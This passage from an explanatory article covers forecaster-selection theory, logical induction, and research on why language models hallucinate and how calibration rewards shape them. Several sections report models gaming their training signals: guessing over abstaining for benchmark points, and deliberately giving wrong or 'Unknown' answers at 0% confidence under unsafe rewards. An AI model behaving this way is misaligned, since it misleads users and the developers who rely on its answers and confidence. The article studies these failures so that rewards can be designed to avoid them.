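3. On these predictions alone, it adds up A's loss minus B's loss, and subtracts a small margin each time in A's favour.
4. It repeats this for every rival and every whole number m, and takes the highest total as A's score.
5. After scoring every forecaster in this way, it copies the prediction of the one with the lowest score.

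In the coin example, EvOp compares only one prediction from each block. After two tails and a head, the first gambler has a total loss of 2 on these predictions and the honest forecaster 0.75. Each coin counts once, so luck averages out as usual. EvOp doesn't need to know the block lengths in advance.

The worst-case comparison in step 4 prevents a bad forecaster from looking good just because most of the others are worse. If the best forecaster is in the pool, every other forecaster is compared with it.

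The margin protects a forecaster that reports the true probability from bad luck. Under squared error, it is ε/m², where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A forecaster whose report is a distance d from the true probability expects to lose an extra d², as the Brier score identity shows. If A reports the true probability, each comparison with a rival is expected to lower A's total, and the margin lowers it further, so a rival that gets ahead by luck needs more and more luck to stay there. If B reports the true probability and A doesn't, A expects to lose at least 1/m² more than B each time. The margin is smaller than that, so A's total is still expected to rise.

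The pool may contain infinitely many forecasters, so EvOp keeps them in a numbered list. It adds A's number to each of A's totals and subtracts B's number and m. A rival far down the list must beat A by a large margin before it affects A's score, so EvOp has to check only finitely many comparisons at any time.

### What the theorem guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the pool contains a forecaster that is optimal on some series of predictions, EvOp's predictions on that series converge to that forecaster's with probability 1. Forecasters may abstain, so one could predict only digits of π, and EvOp would still learn to follow it on those digits.

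In the proof, an optimal forecaster's score never rises above some limit, while the score of any forecaster that keeps differing from it by at least some fixed amount grows without limit. Because the forecasters come from a numbered list, only finitely many can have scores below that limit. Eventually, each of these either agrees with the optimal forecaster or has stopped predicting the series.

Several assumptions make this work:

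- The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere. A forecaster who strays from the best report then always expects to lose noticeably more. Absolute error is a straight line in the report, so it doesn't qualify. On a fair coin, every report has an expected absolute error of 0.5, and EvOp would have no way to tell the honest forecaster from the gamblers.
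- A small change in the report must never change the loss by more than a fixed multiple of that change. This limits how much one unlucky outcome can matter. It excludes log loss, unless forecasters have to stay away from 0% and 100%, as they do on Metaculus.
- The outcome of everything the optimal forecaster predicts must eventually arrive, or EvOp could wait forever on a single comparison.
- The pool must contain an optimal forecaster. If all its members are slightly wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will settle on the least wrong one.

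An optimal forecaster here is one that minimises the expected value of the chosen loss, given what it has observed, so it reports true probabilities only if the loss is proper. For example, the absolute error raised to the power 1.5 meets both conditions on the loss but is improper. Under that loss, EvOp would learn to copy a forecaster that reports about 84% for events with a 70% chance.

EvOp is also extremely slow. Each comparison has to wait for the previous outcome, so growing delays compound. In the coin example, EvOp needs about 11 billion billion predictions to make 20 comparisons between two forecasters. Garrabrant and colleagues give a general bound on this time, but say that calling it weak "is an understatement". If the outcomes come from arbitrary computer programs, there is no bound, because some programs never finish.

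It is also unclear how well the result carries over to real computations, whose outputs aren't random. Garrabrant and colleagues expect EvOp to work on sequences that look random to every forecaster in the pool, but they had no satisfactory definition of looking random to forecasters with limited computing time. They also had no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities to be consistent. For example, it might give a 60% chance that a computation outputs 1 and a 60% chance that it doesn't.

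### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probabilities of mathematical claims as prices. If a claim's price is 50 cents, traders can buy or sell shares in it for that amount. A share is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process slowly produces proofs, which settle more and more claims. The prices change from day to day, and the time each trader takes to compute its trades can grow no faster than some power of the number of days. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computer program can produce such prices.

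One test of the idea uses a version of the coin environment in which each "coin" is a claim that some very distant digit of π is even. The first digit settles one claim, the second settles 10, the third 100 and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits can do no better than say 50% each time, but it will look badly calibrated. The latest digit always settles at least 90% of the claims so far, so after each digit is revealed, either at least 90% or at most 10% of the settled claims are true. The expected calibration error at those points is therefore at least 0.4.

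The limit on risk stops traders from exploiting these prices by gambling. Suppose a trader buys one share in every claim at 50 cents. If the first two digits are odd and the third is even, the trader is $44.50 ahead. If the fourth is odd, the trader is $455.50 behind, and each later block can lose ten times as much as the one before. Because its possible losses have no limit, this strategy doesn't count as exploiting the prices. A trader with a limited budget must be able to cover its losses if every unsettled claim it has bought is false, so it can't stake more than it owns on a block, however many claims the block contains.

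A trader with a limited budget can still profit from a wrong price. Suppose the price stays at 40 cents and half of the digits are even. A trader who stakes 10% of its wealth on each block gains 15% when the digit is even and loses 10% when it is odd. One even and one odd digit together leave it 3.5% richer, so its wealth grows without limit. At 50 cents it would gain or lose 10%, and the same pair would leave it 1% poorer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for new claims approach 50 cents, provided no efficient method can predict the digits. The theorem's conditions come from the earlier coin paper and restrict the frequency of true claims only on selections that put limited weight on the claims made while an outcome is pending, much as EvOp compares one prediction at a time.

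Another of their theorems covers outcomes that do arrive in time. If an efficient method picks out a series of claims, and a fast computation can settle each one before the next prediction, the average difference between the claims' prices and their truth values goes to zero.

Logical induction also goes beyond EvOp in two ways. It doesn't need a pool that contains an optimal forecaster, because a trader can profit from one kind of error without being right about anything else. Its probabilities also become consistent with each other, since a trader could profit if the prices of two claims added up to $1.20 when exactly one of them must be true.

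It is no more practical, however. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take. The criterion also permits bad prices on any finite number of days. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if every probability were set to zero on day 23.

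## Language models graded only on right answers

The forecasters and algorithms in the earlier sections all report probabilities. A language model usually reports only an answer, which most tests grade as right or wrong. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations persist partly because a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version *Nature* published in April 2026, adds experiments with newer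 models.

### Log loss first, right answers later

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text under log loss, so it does best by reporting its actual probability for each token. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions. They compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know".

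If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected mark is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that makes up birthdays for 365 people would on average score one point and make 364 false statements, while abstaining every time would score zero.

The same marking also discourages a model from spreading its probability over several answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model assigns A a 70% chance of being right. Always picking A makes it right 70% of the time, while picking A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time makes it right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The expected mark changes linearly with the probability of picking A, as the expected loss does with absolute error. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward, so if the reward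 is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, training tends to push the probability of picking the most likely answer towards 100%.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, lost some of its calibration during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's histograms for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before this stage, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards the match was worse. But the histograms compare the model before and after all of its reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of the change came from right-or-wrong rewards.

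### Why pretraining produces false statements

A pretrained model will make things up even if every sentence in its training text is true. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

1. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are true and E are false.
2. Build a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked uniformly at random.
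3. Use the language model to take the test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/E, classify the statement as true, and otherwise as false.

The theorem in Kalai and colleagues is that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The classifier can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The test gives it half of 1/E, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test includes it. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model gives each of them at most 1/E, which adds up to no more than V/E. But a calibrated model puts about as much of its total probability on these unlikely-looking statements as the training text does, so most of what it writes in that range has to be false.

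Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and a model that has never seen the real birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is ½. With δ = 0, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual rate of false statements is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

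The model assigns some text a probability above the cutoff, and δ is the difference between that text's share of the training data and its share of the model's own output. Training with log loss tends to keep δ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would lower the loss. A model that answered everything with "I don't know" would never say anything false, but its δ would be large because such answers are much less common in the training text.

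For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false answers is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next thing will be new. Here that share estimates how often the model will face a question about a fact it has never seen. The exact bound subtracts δ and two corrections. For birthdays, one is 2/364, and the other is about 0.12 with a million training examples and 0.005 with a billion.

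This fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though most publications are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues attribute those to a second cause, which is that the model can't represent the pattern well. Their simplest example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore can't match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right sentences, and it must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common.

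The theorem applies only to calibrated models, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A database of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to any question it doesn't contain never hallucinates. A good assistant should be miscalibrated in this sense, because it should admit ignorance more often than the training text does. It can still give accurate confidence levels when asked.

### How benchmarks mark "I don't know"

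Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how abstaining would affect a model's scores. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix works; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

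The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So a model might still score higher by making something up.

Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first as written and then with an instruction to guess if unsure:

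| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Graded on accuracy alone, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini in the first comparison, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

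### Stating a threshold

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty as part of the question. The instructions state a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Exams such as the American SAT once penalised wrong answers too. Announcing the penalty is less usual in tests of language models.

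A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint says 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.2 points for answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule is the ordinary right-or-wrong marking. Giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentives, and Kalai and colleagues use that version in their experiments because it is easier to explain.

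Under this score, a model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a model does best by answering whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and by abstaining whether it is 5% or 74% sure. In forecasting terms, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Asking the same question at several thresholds narrows the range. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence should be between 75% and 90%.

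Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at every stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when that chance is below it. An evaluator can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

Announcing the threshold matters because, if it is unstated, no single model is best for every possible value. A developer who thinks an error should lose 1 point will prefer a different model from a developer who thinks it should lose 9. A model that is given the penalty can adjust to either.

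To test whether this would change which methods developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues scored a simple method for reducing hallucinations under both kinds of marking. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tested the method on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. In the table, the first figure in each cell is without the check and the second is with it. The first two columns cover questions with no stated scoring rule, and their rates of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a penalty. For the last column, the models were told in the question that abstaining earns half credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1, and the score uses that penalty.

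| | Right | Wrong | Score with stated threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it cuts GPT-5's errors by about two thirds. With the stated threshold, the check improves every score. It would also have improved scores under an unannounced penalty of 1, so most of this benefit comes from the penalty itself. But announcing the penalty helped the models even without the check. GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule.

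The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models on questions like these.

### Training for behavioral calibration

In December 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues tried that in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. For each problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt using the wording Kalai and colleagues had suggested, and based the reward on the matching penalty.

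As training with random thresholds went on, the model gave fewer false answers, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold. Even at t = 0, where there is no reason to abstain, it declined too many questions and often got fewer right than a model trained with the ordinary reward. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since one in a hundred random thresholds is above 0.99, where the penalty for an error exceeds 99 points.

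They had more success with a model that states its confidence alongside its answer and gets a reward from a strictly proper score of that number. A simple rule then turns the number into a decision by withholding any answer whose confidence is below t. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, the results were:

| | Problems solved | Right answer has the higher confidence | Right decision at t = 0.5 | Calibration error |
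|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36.1% | 78.6% | 38.8% | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 90.2% | 78.2% | 0.177 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 70.6% | 71.8% | 0.160 |

The second column of figures gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The third counts a decision as right if the model gives a correct answer or withholds an incorrect one. The retrained Qwen model scored 78% on this measure, compared with about 60% if it had always abstained. It also solved as many problems as before, which suggests that a model can express uncertainty without becoming less able.

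Wu and colleagues also got good confidence estimates from the critic, a second network in their reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to predict the reward by minimising squared error. When they rewarded the model only for right answers, the critic's estimates had a calibration error of 0.061, the lowest of any method they tested on these problems. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore produce a well-calibrated estimate during training without rewarding the model for including it in its answers.

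The evidence that the skill carries over to other subjects is weaker. Maths training with the confidence reward lowered the calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.821 to 0.459. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but higher than Grok 4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with leading models. The trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. At t = 0.5 it made the right decision 54% of the time, whereas declining every question would have been right 94% of the time.

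### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

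Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, from October 2026, defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on this version, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%.

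Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and didn't fully answer the other 9%, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. It leads because of its high accuracy, despite guessing often.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, is 80% sure of each answer, and its confidence is accurate, so it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. All 20 responses that aren't correct are wrong answers, not refusals, so its hallucination rate is 100%, even though answering was the best choice at any confidence threshold below 80%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

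Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, is a major leaderboard. It now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, but it can also penalise a right answer. For example, a model might get 79 of 100 questions right, get 12 wrong and decline 9. Correctly answering one of those 9 would raise its accuracy by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index, but would also raise its hallucination rate from 12/21 to 12/20, which takes off 0.14. The hallucination rate has the same kind of flaw as the Brier skill score, because it divides by a number that depends on the outcomes. The net score would avoid this, since each question adds to it separately.

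### Objections

The survey of benchmarks shows what their scoring rewards, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Developers have other reasons to want honest models, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. They reply that many methods for reducing hallucinations exist, and that each is harder to adopt if it lowers the headline score. The consistency-check experiment supports the point about adoption. None of these studies measured how much less models would hallucinate if the major benchmarks changed.

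Grading is only one cause of wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also list errors repeated from the training text, questions unlike any the model has seen, and tasks that no computer could do in a reasonable time. A threshold can't supply missing knowledge, but it can make "I don't know" the better response when a model has some sign that it is likely to be wrong. It helps less when the model is confidently mistaken.

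OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. This is a reply to another objection, that better models with web search will soon know nearly everything and have little left to guess. Even with search, a model may fail to find a private person's birthday, and right-or-wrong marking then still rewards a made-up date.

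Kalai and colleagues concede that their thresholds are artificial, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't. A test could instead ask ordinary questions and grade the answers with an unstated penalty suited to the subject, which would show whether the model can judge the stakes for itself. Someone would then have to decide how much more to penalize a false statement about a lift's weight limit than a false expansion of an acronym.

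Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, already ask for a confidence level and report calibration error. Most models had calibration errors above 70% on that exam when Kalai and colleagues looked in mid-2025. They object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question falsely and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Grading responses only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out most of the ways people express doubt. A model can also hedge, omit an uncertain detail, respond with a clarifying question, or give "autumn" instead of an uncertain exact date. It can state a probability too, although Kalai and colleagues point out that this can sound odd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

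## Language models rewarded for stated confidence

A right-or-wrong reward is the same whether a model's stated confidence is 51% or 99%, so Wu and colleagues also based the reward on stated confidence. But a reward for accurate confidence can conflict with a reward for right answers, because the easiest way for a model to make its confidence accurate is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0%.

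Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two in a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where higher is better. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

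p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Stating q = p removes the last term and leaves an expected reward of p². If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. If it finds an answer with an 80% chance of being right and states 80%, its expected reward rises to 0.64. Choosing better answers and stating confidence accurately both increase the expected reward.

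However, the same gain in accuracy adds more to the expected reward when accuracy is already high. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a correctness-only reward, both gains add 0.10.

### Results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have to be unsure. They then tested it on questions with both paragraphs, and on six other data sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

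| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other data sets | Calibration error, other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When asked for its confidence after training, the correctness-only model almost always gave a figure between 90% and 100%. On the other data sets, its calibration was worse than before training. RLCR roughly halved the correctness-only model's calibration error, to 0.21, which is still large. The averages also include CommonsenseQA, where the correctness-only model looked well calibrated by luck, because it claimed 85–100% as usual and all the models got about 90% of the questions right.

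Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. RLCR got 72.7% of maths questions right, against 72.9% for the correctness-only reward, and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects it cut calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.9% against 52.5%.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not from having the model think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis. The method also lowered the error on HotpotQA for two other open models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. In both cases accuracy stayed within a point of the correctness-only model's.

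### When a proper score rewards wrong answers

Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding calibration alone, by continuing to train their correctness-trained model on the Brier score. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which is the best possible strategy under that reward. They prevented the collapse by applying the reward to the analysis and the confidence but not to the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

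Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose log loss replaces the squared term. An honest model with an even chance of being right expects 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it gets nothing for correctness and loses nothing for calibration, so it earns 0. The table shows the expected reward for an honest model:

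| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With twice the Brier score, the cutoff is 50%. Both scores are strictly proper, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence in whatever answer it gives, but propriety doesn't ensure that it gives its best answer.

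Damani and colleagues tested the log-loss version on an artificial task. The model was shown up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. When rewarded with log loss, it answered "−1" with 0% confidence almost every time. It made real predictions under the Brier score and got 34.4% of them right, with a calibration error of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the log-loss version showed no sign of deliberately answering wrong. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score.

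### A condition for accuracy and honesty together

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this exploit. They let a right answer with confidence q earn f(q) and a wrong one earn g(q), where f and g can be any smooth functions. The reward never favours a worse answer or a dishonest confidence exactly when:

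1. f never falls and g never rises as q increases, and q · f′(q) + (1 − q) · g′(q) = 0 for every q.
2. As q approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes the confidence score proper. To see why the second is enough for accuracy, write the expected reward of an honest model as V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p). Its slope is

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p)]

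and the first condition makes the bracket zero. Better answers therefore pay as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, the gap between them is smallest near zero confidence, so that is the only place a designer has to check.

When the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier score, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer approaches 1 − k as stated confidence approaches zero. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe weight, because with any larger k a wrong answer could earn more than a right one. With log loss, the gap falls without limit, so no weight is safe unless the model's confidence has a minimum above 0%. If that minimum is 1/203, a weight of about 0.19 works. The threshold grading that Kalai and colleagues proposed also fits this framework. Averaging it over thresholds always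 gives a safe reward, and weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward.

Tan and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. Its accuracy on questions from HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random was:

| Reward | Safe? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | yes, but ignores confidence | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
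| Correctness minus Brier score | yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | no | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | no | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | only above 1/203 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The two unsafe rewards did the most damage, in relative terms, on hard questions, where deliberate failure is most advantageous. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both rewards reduced accuracy to about zero at every level of difficulty on a set of difficult maths problems. They did little harm on the ordinary HotpotQA questions, so a developer who tested such a reward on only one data set could miss the problem.

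Even a safe reward can reduce accuracy. One that gives q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one meets both conditions. But on the easier problems in the difficult maths set, training with it led to 33% accuracy, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The conditions identify the behaviour that receives the most reward, but training may not find it.

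Tan and colleagues also point out that two recently proposed rewards aren't proper. One, from Zhengzhao Ma and colleagues, penalises the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Without the smoothing, this penalty would be absolute error. The other, from Gaoxiang Luo and colleagues, rewards a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. This reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

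### Rewarding the probability of the sampled answer

Some models don't state a confidence at all. They choose from a list of options by giving each one a probability, which other software can read directly. A simpler reward is available for these models. The model samples an option a according to its probabilities, and earns

c_a − p_a

where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and p_a is the probability the model gave it. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, trace this reward to an open-source model by Anthony Maio and show that training on it lowers the Brier score.

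A basic policy-gradient algorithm makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. It does so by moving the model's parameters along the gradient of ln p_a, written ∇ ln p_a. The average update is

Σ_a p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ ln p_a = Σ_a (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (p_a − c_a)²

The first step uses p_a ∇ ln p_a = ∇p_a. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the update reduces this score on average, even though each sample shows only whether one option was right.

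This works only because the algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number, ignoring its dependence on the model's own probabilities. Suppose there are two options and the first is right in 70% of similar cases. The algorithm stops updating when the model gives that option 70%, even though the average reward is 0 there and is highest, at 0.02, when the model gives it 60%. A developer who looked only at the average reward would conclude that the reward encourages underconfidence.

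The reverse can happen too, and a sensible-looking reward can lead to a bad update. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, considers rewarding the sampled option with 1 minus the squared error of its own probability. Suppose there are three options and A is right:

| Option | Probability | 1 minus squared error | Correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|
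| A (right) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 40% | 0.84 | −0.40 |
| C | 10% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Under the squared-error reward, the least likely wrong option earns the most, because the model correctly gave it a low probability. The algorithm then makes that option more likely. In one of Yuan's runs, accuracy on questions with an ordered scale of answers fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. Using correctness minus probability or correctness alone as the reward didn't cause this collapse.

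Rescaling the rewards can also spoil a proper score. Damani and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. GRPO normally divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but they left this step out. Yuan cites a finding by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec that this division pushes forecasts to the extremes.

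The reason is the same as for absolute error. Suppose a model's responses all forecast the same event, with confidences scattered closely around 70%. Under the Brier score, each extra point of confidence gains 0.006 if the event happens and loses 0.014 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the expected gain equals the expected loss, since 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014. But the rewards are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, by the same ratio. Dividing the rewards by their spread therefore makes the gain and the loss equal in size, and because the event is more likely to happen than not, training pushes the forecast towards 100%.

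In October 2026, Gan, Lee and Kang (*SanSi*) tested a reward of correctness minus probability, without the division. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, then for 800 steps on this reward, sampling 32 answers per question. They compared it with the same model trained for all 1,000 steps on the sum of log loss and the Brier score. On 10,027 test questions, accuracy was 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% with the supervised loss. Calibration error was lower with the reward, 0.076 against 0.093, and was lower in all three repetitions. But the model trained on the reward was worse at recognising questions that lacked the evidence needed to answer them. It confidently chose an option on 21.6% of these, against 17.5% for the supervised version.

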